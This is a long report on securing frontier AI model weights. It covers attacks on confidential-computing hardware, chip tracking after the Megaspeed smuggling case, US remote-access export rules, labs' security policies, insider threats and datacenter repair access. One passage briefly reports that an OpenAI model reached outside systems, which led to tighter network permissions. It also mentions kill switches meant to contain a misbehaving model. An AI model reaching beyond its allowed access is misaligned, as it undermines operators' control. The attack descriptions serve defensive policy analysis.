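The most serious published attack needs physical access to the server. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue presented TEE.fail, in which they analysed traffic between a server's CPU and its memory by placing a device between them. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD CPUs, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines.

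They also showed that the stolen keys defeat Nvidia's protection. An unprotected machine can present itself as a protected one, and a lab's key server might then give it the key to the weights. Encrypting weights for particular chips would help if the server refused unknown machines, but not if the stolen keys came from a machine on the approved list.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Neither company had promised to stop such attacks, but OpenAI had asked that datacenter technicians, and anyone who bribes one, be unable to reach the weights, and technicians can open servers. For now, a lab has to rely on guards, locked cages and vetted staff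 for part of the protection it hoped to get from the chip. The SL5 draft asks for tamper-resistant chips inside sealed rooms.

Other attacks have needed only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan CPUs. The researchers exploited a firmware flaw to run their own code on the CPU's security processor, then read out the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. Anyone who holds that secret can presumably compute the keys for newer firmware, so an update may not make the chip trustworthy again. Unmitigated Risk lists another AMD flaw, which Google found in February 2025. The flaw let an attacker load malicious microcode, the CPU's low-level instructions, because the CPU did not check signatures securely enough.

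Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in the H100 itself and found that it encrypts the content of the commands it exchanges with the CPU but leaves most of the accompanying information readable. An attacker who controls the server could follow what the H100 is doing and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop commands. They also found 1,042 readable control settings whose purpose Nvidia has not documented. They reported their findings to Nvidia. None of this amounts to stealing weights, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a system whose specifications are secret.

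Accelerators may hold weights unencrypted, so an attack that reads their memory could expose the weights. In *GPUBreach* (2026), a program on a workstation graphics chip gained access to other programs' memory and recovered a private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The experiment did not involve Nvidia's confidential mode, so it doesn't show that the attack works there. Weights would in one way be an easier target than the key, because a model in use may stay in memory for days, while the key was there for less than a millisecond.

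Flaws in ordinary software around the chips can also be dangerous. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in isolated packages called containers use the accelerators. A malicious program could escape its container and take full control of the server. Managed AI services at every major cloud provider rely on the toolkit, according to *AI is Critical Infrastructure* by Eclypsium, a company that sells hardware-security monitoring. Confidential computing is meant for this situation, since it assumes an attacker already controls the server. However, it protects only customers who use it and can't stop an attacker from shutting the machine down.

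### If someone gets the maker's keys

A thief who steals one chip's attestation key can impersonate that chip, but the maker's own keys would be far more useful. Someone who could sign both Nvidia's firmware and its list of expected measurements could install firmware that leaks weights and still pass the lab's checks. Someone with Nvidia's certificate keys could make a fake accelerator appear genuine.

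A government could order the maker to sign something with these keys instead of stealing them. A foreign customer might worry about such an order from Washington, while an American lab would probably worry more about a foreign agent working for the supplier. There seems to be no public case of either involving AI accelerators, but that is only weak reassurance because both sides would have reason to keep it secret.

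Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the service provider must guarantee that the keys behind its attestation haven't leaked. A cloud provider can promise this for hardware it designs itself, but if it buys the chips from Nvidia, it is mostly passing on Nvidia's assurance. The lab could depend less on any one company by requiring separate proofs from several before it releases the weights. It already needs one from the CPU's maker and one from Nvidia, but a successful attack on the CPU can currently defeat both.

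### A sealed box for the weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, which would go much further than confidential computing. A single tamper-resistant device would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them. Users could send questions and receive answers, but the hardware would have no command for reading out the weights.

Today's protected accelerators still run general-purpose programs and depend on many other components, including the CPU, its firmware, an operating system and Nvidia's drivers. A flaw in any of these may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers. It would write the weights once into a separate part of its memory, and fixed circuits would prevent the weights from reaching the part that holds questions and answers. Because it would be relatively simple, engineers might be able to prove mathematically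 that it behaves as intended, which is probably impossible for an ordinary accelerator with billions of transistors.

Banks and certificate authorities already guard encryption keys with sealed devices called hardware security modules. These contain fairly simple chips, but a weight module would need something close to a full accelerator. It would also have to detect attempts to open it and erase its secrets in time. Existing tamper-resistance standards were not written for attacks by the most capable states. Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to such attacks would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years away. The proposal's suggested target is a loss of speed below 10 percent.

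Even a perfect module would leak information, because users can train another model on its answers. The proposal suggests limiting how much detail each answer contains, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet developed the theory needed to show that such an interface is safe. The module would also protect only a finished model, so the lab would have to train the model elsewhere and then destroy or protect every other copy.

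Somebody would have to hold the keys that a module uses to prove its identity. In confidential computing, the chip supplier normally holds them. The proposal mentions that this could be arranged differently but doesn't specify how. The choice would have to be made early, because a module whose maker can sign any firmware update would have the same weakness as today's chips.

### Everything around the chip

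Attestation can show that an accelerator is genuine, but it reveals little about the cables, cooling and power equipment around it. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with this equipment before installation. According to Eclypsium, a single AI server can contain parts from dozens of companies, each with its own firmware. On some boards, even the check of Nvidia's firmware starts on a separate security chip made by Microchip, another American company.

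Eclypsium recommends that operators compare new equipment with its expected configuration, keep records of the firmware on every kind of device, and repeat the checks during use and before resale. It also warns that an updated device may not be clean, because an attacker may have got in before the update and left something behind. This advice is sensible, though Eclypsium sells the tools for following it. Such checks work best when the supplier publishes what the correct firmware looks like, as Nvidia does for its accelerators.

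Attestation is harder for rack-sized machines. In a talk at the CC Summit (2026), Nvidia planned to discuss the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, CPUs and network switches as one system. If one switch fails attestation, the operator has to decide whether to stop the whole rack. Nvidia is also extending attestation to monitoring customers' fleets of chips, which is related to checking where the chips are.

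AI datacenters depend on some components made in China. According to IAPS, Chinese intelligence could tamper with these components in the factory, or the Chinese government could cut off the supply. Inspection helps against tampering if the inspectors know what to look for, but it doesn't prevent a cutoff. Buying from another country reduces both risks, though IAPS cautions that components from elsewhere can also contain backdoors.

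IAPS wants the Commerce Department to work with the departments of Defense and Homeland Security to find out which components come from China. Commerce could then discourage their use through its rules on foreign technology and conditions on chip exports. It would make sense to start with parts that contain firmware or carry data, since tampering with a network switch could help a spy more than tampering with a pipe. Cooling and power equipment also matters, because an attacker could use it to shut down a training run.

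IAPS also proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, add two programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. They would fund research that suppliers have little reason to pay for themselves. The chairs of the supply-chain discussion at NIST's July workshop came from NIST and Tech Mahindra, an IT services company, rather than from a chip maker.

### Whether labs and agencies have changed the chips

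Nvidia had already built the H100's protections when OpenAI made its request. The request may have influenced later generations, which encrypt the links between accelerators, but Nvidia could also have made those changes for other customers who wanted stronger protection. *AI Security Priorities* notes that companies in regulated industries often demand assurance that an AI provider can't see their data.

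The labs' influence is easier to see in the systems built around the chips. *AI Security Priorities* describes OpenAI working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to the machines that answer users' requests. In these partnerships, a lab can decide which program may receive the weights and who controls the key server, but it has to accept the chip as it is.

OpenAI has advertised for a hardware security architect whose duties include working with partners to align new hardware with its trusted computing requirements. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, has called for kill switches in AI clusters, monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and secure ways to run programs on CPUs and accelerators, according to TechRadar. Some of these measures would help contain a misbehaving model as well as prevent theft.

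OpenAI has also developed its own accelerator for running finished models, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom, and plans to start using it by the end of 2026. Designing its own chip lets a lab include protections from the start without waiting for Nvidia. It is unclear whether Jalapeño has the features that OpenAI requested in 2024. If it does, OpenAI will also have taken on Nvidia's role in attestation, and its customers will need a way to check the chip without relying only on OpenAI.

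There is even less public evidence that intelligence agencies have shaped the design of commercial accelerators. NSPM-11 allows agencies to do joint research with companies, and Nevo wants them to share anti-tamper technology, but neither shows that an agency has influenced a chip's design. An agency may have privately advised Nvidia, AMD or Google about the attacks it expects. It would have good reason to keep that advice secret, because foreign services could learn from a published list of fixes which of their methods the agency had discovered.

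## How chip makers check where chips are and who uses them

Chip suppliers can also influence datacenters through their terms of sale. When operators badly want accelerators and can't switch to another supplier, they will accept terms they would otherwise refuse. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol in Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips.

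Export law gives suppliers another reason to set terms. US export controls apply to an accelerator for its whole life, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025), so a foreign operator can break American law without exporting anything. Since November 2026 the law has also pushed suppliers to find out who their customers' customers are. These terms are mainly meant to keep American computing power from Chinese companies, and protecting models is at most a side effect.

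### The Megaspeed investigation

The terms became much stricter after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore datacenter company. US officials reportedly suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) gives a timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In 2025 officials visited Megaspeed for an inspection and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By June 2025 Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

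Jensen Huang described Nvidia's own checks to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at all the boxes (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel then stopped the sales.

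Huang had sounded much more confident before. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. About a year later he said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the accelerators. He may have meant only the installed ones, but a count that leaves out unopened boxes provides little evidence about smuggling.

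At the hearing, Jensen Huang admitted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai datacenter reportedly linked to Alice Huang, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed they had originally gone to an unnamed Malaysian customer. That is good evidence that the servers were diverted, but it doesn't establish who diverted them.

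China denies the allegation that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, and NPR could not independently verify it. Jensen Huang testified that they had a sexual relationship from late 2024 to early 2026 and that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information (Reuters' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*). Nvidia decided to stop selling to her company during that period, but he said he learned of the decision only later.

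The lack of any official finding against Nvidia doesn't clear it. Federal investigators seem not to have interviewed Huang or his team about smuggling, according to *Jensen Huang begins with ignorance and ends with arrogance* (2026), an opinion column in The Business Times. Huang's return as CEO after 11 days wasn't a finding in his favour either. President Trump said he had pressed the board to reinstate Huang and doubted that it would have done so otherwise (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

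### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced accelerators could still rent them in datacenters outside China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it.

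A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign datacenter that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in any of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit, as would 334 of the newer B200s.

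BIS expects the seller to collect the datacenter operator's records of its customer checks, including who ultimately owns each customer, so the seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. If the operator refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. In practice, companies that sell chips and servers have to demand these records as a condition of sale.

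A foreign operator that starts renting computing above the limit to a Chinese company needs a licence even for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

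BIS may not have had the power to do all this. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the law supports every part of the rule. Even if a court struck some of it down, Nvidia could keep similar conditions in its own contracts.

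### What Nvidia announced

On 30 November, the day before House committees questioned Huang in private, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators.

Nvidia had presented the software in December 2025 as an optional service for tracking the temperature, power use and performance of a customer's chips. The operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The software can also use attestation to confirm that Blackwell and Rubin chips are genuine, but Nvidia doesn't offer this check for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't switch a chip off, and that smugglers could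 decline to install it because it was optional. The new requirement makes it mandatory for foreign neoclouds, at least formally.

Nvidia says the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* instead describes Nvidia as the verifier. The difference matters because if customers assemble the evidence, the inspector needs an independent list of the chips it should cover. Tom's Hardware reported earlier in November that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

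Nvidia also said it would continue visiting customers after delivery to check that its products were still where they should be. Megaspeed had obstructed some of the earlier visits.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 datacenter accelerators, but doesn't say how many belong to foreign neoclouds. A study by the non-profit C4ADS linked Megaspeed, a suspect customer, to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. That would buy about 115,000 accelerators if each one, with its share of the server, cost about $40,000, a figure assumed here for illustration. Fleet Intelligence may therefore cover fewer accelerators than Megaspeed alone bought.

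TechRadar says Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date. Nvidia's most obvious sanction is to stop selling to an operator, as it did with Megaspeed. This would hurt an operator that needs the next generation of chips, but not one that already has all the chips it wants.

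Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will oversee export controls and report to both CEO Jensen Huang and the board. It was still considering candidates when it announced the post. A new vice president for global intelligence will lead a team of former government staff that deals with the intelligence agencies and assesses the national security risks of products and customers. After Nvidia's general counsel testified in private, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

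### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and each millisecond the chip takes to reply adds 100 km to the estimate.

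Suppose the server is in Singapore:

| Time until the reply | Greatest distance | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Bangkok, about 1,400 km away |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, remains possible |

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make light travel faster. Adding delay only makes the chip look further away, so a slow reply proves very little. The method works well in Singapore because even the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. It is harder to use in Bangkok, a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, because only a reply within about 8 milliseconds would rule out China. An inspector could narrow the area down further by using several servers in different places.

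A smuggler could defeat the method by putting another machine near the server to answer in the chip's place. Requiring a signed reply, as in attestation, prevents this unless the smuggler has extracted the chip's key. An adversary could also use a chain of radio links, since radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. The chip could then be up to 50% farther away than the fibre estimate, so a cautious inspector would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

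The simplest way to evade a location check is to leave the chip disconnected. A computer still in its box can't send a reply, whether it is in Malaysia or Shanghai. Inspectors therefore need to compare the replies with a list of every chip sold and search for the chips that didn't reply.

In December 2025 an unnamed Nvidia official said a new feature would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. But Nvidia's November 2026 announcement doesn't mention communication delays, and TecnoAndroid notes that the company hasn't said how it will verify locations during audits. Outsiders therefore can't tell how easily a smuggler could fool the required version.

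China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could.

### Whether the seller should do the checking

Nvidia loses a customer whenever it discovers a smuggler, so it has a financial motive not to search thoroughly for smuggling. Critics can point out that Huang publicly ruled out diversion five months after his general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia's trade association told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory chip tracking was "potentially infeasible".

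Nvidia's engineers seem to have thought chip tracking was feasible, despite an industry group's doubts. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored a tracking bill, said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said the representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

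Defenders of the arrangement can reply that only the seller can reliably verify the hardware. Nvidia knows which chips it made, can check their signatures, and can refuse the next order without waiting for a court. A government inspector walking through a datacenter with ten thousand accelerators can't easily tell whether fifty are missing or swapped.

This reply is right about identifying chips, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole job to Nvidia. Commerce says its own monitoring first picked up the suspicious activity at Megaspeed, and its officials inspected the company in person. Nvidia stopped the sales only after Commerce started investigating. It would be better for Nvidia to supply the tool and the list of chips, and for BIS to receive the results directly, including a list of every chip that did not respond. An official who doesn't have to worry about Nvidia's sales could then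 decide what to do about a large customer.

### Chip-security bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was close to making some of this compulsory. Three bills had received the last congressional approval they needed to go into the final version of the annual defence bill, according to anonymous sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They were not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

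The Chip Security Act is the closest to Nvidia's programme. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, as Shepardson and colleagues report.

The tracking might be quite weak. The version that a House committee passed in March gave Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose between several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The people who spoke to Eastland said that the bills had changed little since. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. She wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. She says she has no legal experience,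 but the Megaspeed boxes support her point.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas datacenters, which could supply some of the legal authority that WilmerHale found doubtful. The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so it has little to do with datacenter security.

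Nvidia's position has shifted. In 2025 it led successful lobbying against a bill that would have given American customers priority for its chips. In its November 2026 announcement, it said it trusted Congress to set appropriate limits, and it supported legislation to authorise the remote-access rule.

### Protecting the model on the chip

Tracking chips and checking customers are meant to keep computing power from an adversary, but a lab also needs to protect its models from people who can already reach the machines. A spy can copy a model's weights from an accelerator that is exactly where Nvidia expects it to be. The November rule removed the Biden administration's export control on model weights, which BIS had already decided not to enforce. Neither the remote-access rule nor Nvidia's new requirement covers datacenters in the United States.

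The same tools could still sometimes help a lab. Before releasing the key to its weights, a lab could require proof that an accelerator is in an approved country, as well as proof that it is genuine. This would be most useful for copies of a model at overseas sites. An operator's ownership checks might also reveal that a company linked to a hostile state is renting machines next to the lab's.

Tracking can conflict with strict security. Fleet Intelligence sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, but the SL5 draft allows no connection between its isolated network and the outside. A lab that wanted both tracking and SL5 security would need a version of Fleet Intelligence that keeps the checking server inside the building, or inspectors to count the chips by hand. A foreign intelligence service that broke into Nvidia's cloud might also learn where a customer keeps its accelerators and, from their power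 use, when a large training run is under way.

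## How labs and datacenter operators divide the work

Frontier labs publish safety policies that promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve developers with such a policy when the 2025 versions were in force. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and later by Meta and xAI. The labs can rewrite these policies and often do. The policies make promises about models, but the model weights are often stored in datacenters that the labs don't own.

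### What the first three labs promise

Anthropic sets a model's security requirements according to what the model could help someone do. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons gets a set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and at the time described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

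For more dangerous models, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could stand in for the few experts able to design a new biological weapon, or could automate the work of a top research team, Anthropic thinks the industry should have security roughly in line with SL4. In the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. For automated research, it plans to run experimental projects on extreme security and closely monitor its own development work. It argues that a lab that stops to improve its security may fall behind less careful rivals. But it promises to delay a model that automates research if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong protections.

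Anthropic has weakened its security promises twice since the start of 2025. In May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights, from the threats it promises to guard against, along with any insider working for a state. It reasoned that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to that risk. This reasoning makes sense for terrorism but much less for a foreign state, which needs only one such employee. An intelligence agency would probably rank that employee among the most serious threats.

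The second change came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Under the new policy, Anthropic's firmest promises depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that a High rating in biology and chemistry, cyber attacks or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical one. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development.

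That omission became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical in cyber security. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It did this because a model had reached outside systems, but fewer outgoing connections also make theft harder.

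OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, addresses datacenters more directly. It lists measures to protect unreleased weights, including access controls and inspections at the sites that host them. To guard against insider threats, OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. The framework doesn't specify which outside attackers the measures should withstand or who carries out the inspections. The wording would allow anything from a surprise visit by OpenAI's own security staff to a form that the operator fills in once a year.

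Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also ties protections to capability levels. In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind raised the security it expects against misuse to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, welcomes the increase but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

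| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | High or Critical capability in three areas | Capability levels for each risk |
| Attackers | Mostly non-state; sophisticated insiders excluded | Insiders; no class of outside attacker named | For misuse, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Rented datacenters | ASL-3 applies in every cloud, according to Anthropic | Inspections at hosting sites | Google runs its own datacenters |
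| Main changes since 2025 | Weaker promises about insiders and pausing; new goals for buildings | Tighter research systems; framework under revision | SL2 raised to SL2+ |

None of the three promises to stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. Google DeepMind's change is the clearest improvement on paper.

### Whose employees count as insiders

Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) starts from the premise that a lab's weights are at most as safe as the datacenters it rents. In late 2025, Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, among others. Its Claude models were on sale in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds and had just arrived on Microsoft's, so copies of the weights presumably sat in many ordinary datacenters.

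Habryka imagined a senior executive at one of those companies ordering staff to steal a model's weights. The staff could alter the access logs, or quietly direct a new copy of the model to a machine they chose, and then read the weights from its memory. Habryka argued that if they could do this without too much difficulty, Anthropic had broken its promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. A colleague instead argued that people at partner companies with authorised access counted as insiders, citing the broad definition on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders in May. Habryka had assumed that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people, and he estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 under this definition. The colleague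 doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights.

A theft ordered by a cloud company's executives seems unlikely. Habryka himself put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would attempt one within a year at about 6 percent, and he didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless. The wide definition of "insider" matters more for a technician bribed by a foreign intelligence service. If that technician counts as an insider, the policy excluded the case that an intelligence agency would worry about most.

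The Anthropic employee said he would push for clearer wording. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic instead removed the detailed list of attackers, and with it the passage they had argued about. The older policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. The current policy does not, though the executive in charge of it must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

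### Who may open a machine

Repairs are a good test of how labs and datacenter operators divide security work, because hardware in AI datacenters fails constantly and a technician who can replace a part can also remove a disk or attach a spying device.

Suppose a lab decides that nobody may open a machine that handles its weights without a repair order, and that staff must disconnect the machine from the network first. The lab rents from a cloud provider. The provider leases the hall from a building owner, who hires a contractor to look after the cooling. The rule then has to pass through several contracts:

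| Party | Where it can write the rule | What it can normally inspect | What it pays for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Its contract with the cloud provider | Audit reports, and the site if the contract allows | A higher price, or machines reserved for it |
| Cloud provider | Its lease and its repair contracts | Its own halls, machines and logs | Cages, cameras, software for repair orders |
| Building owner | Its contracts with guards and maintenance firms | Entrances, shared areas, plant rooms | Guards and visitor checks |
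| Contractor | Its employment contracts | Its own staff files | Screening, training, waiting time |

Each contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. If the provider promises the lab that only authorised people will enter the hall, and the provider's lease authorises the building owner's cooling engineers, the engineers can enter without anyone breaking a promise. To prevent this, the lab has to require the provider to impose the lab's access rules on every company below it in the chain of contracts. The lab also needs inspection rights in each of those contracts, because a right to audit the provider doesn't let it inspect a plant room that the provider doesn't control. The companies mostly pass the costs on in their prices, so the lab ends up paying for the contractor's screening without seeing the results.

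Amazon publicly tells all its cloud customers that it secures the buildings and hardware, while they secure what they run on them. But the contracts between frontier labs and their cloud providers are secret, and Clinton told Habryka that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any lab has the right to watch a repair or reject a technician. NIST's draft doesn't specify who should have those rights either.

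A customer of a large cloud usually gets an auditor's report instead of a tour. OpenAI lists one common kind, a SOC 2 Type II audit, among the checks on its own controls. The auditor examines whether a company's controls worked as it described them over a period of months. The audit might reveal that technicians had skipped the repair orders, but not necessarily that the company had written a bad rule.

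A lab can depend on fewer outside companies by running its own datacenters, as Anthropic has begun to do. Anthropic's *Data Center Security Engineer*, a job advertisement, describes the company's move from cloud tenant to operator. Outside site operators still do the repairs in these datacenters, and many of the security rules still depend on people following procedure. The new engineer is to enforce these rules with technical barriers. A machine due for repair would drop off the network automatically, a technician would need an open work order to get access, and a sensor would record that somebody had opened the case. Before the machine returned to service, the system would check its attestation and the records for any new part rather than rely on the operator's word alone.

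Anthropic also wants to avoid creating "friction that gets routed around". For example, a site operator who has to restart a training run overnight has a strong reason to prop open a door that is supposed to stay locked.

At its own sites, the lab hires and pays the guards directly. Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* gives the person hired a budget for guard companies, security installers and general contractors, and responsibility for holding them to agreed service levels. The job also covers colocation sites, where the lab puts its machines in a building that another company operates. At those sites the lab is a tenant again and has to negotiate with the operator.

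### Checking the people

With an applicant's written permission, a private employer in the United States can buy a background report on convictions, past jobs, education and sometimes debts. In California, most employers must make a conditional job offer before they ask about convictions. Federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors.

The lab can learn more by watching its own systems after it hires someone. In plans it first published in 2024, Anthropic (2026) described giving staff only temporary access to weights, after a colleague's approval, and planting fake weights to catch anyone looking for the real ones. It also planned regular searches of its premises for surveillance equipment. Unlike background checks, these measures also work against somebody who was honest when the lab hired them.

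A government clearance adds a check of records that no employer can see. Federal investigators check intelligence and police files, interview former colleagues and neighbours, and ask about debts and foreign relatives. Lying on the application form is a crime. The government keeps checking clearance holders after it grants the clearance.

However, a lab can't get clearances for its staff on its own. An agency has to sponsor each person on the grounds that they need classified information, and a commercial model's weights are not classified. Clearances are also limited to US citizens, with rare and limited exceptions, so many of the labs' technical staff can't get them. A lab that wants government help with vetting therefore needs something else, such as the name checks that agencies may offer under NSPM-11.

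A lab also can't decide on its own to hire only Americans. Federal law generally forbids employers to turn away permanent residents and refugees because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. It separately bans discrimination by national origin. People on temporary visas have less protection. The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident, according to Mint, so OpenAI probably could not have rejected him for his citizenship alone.

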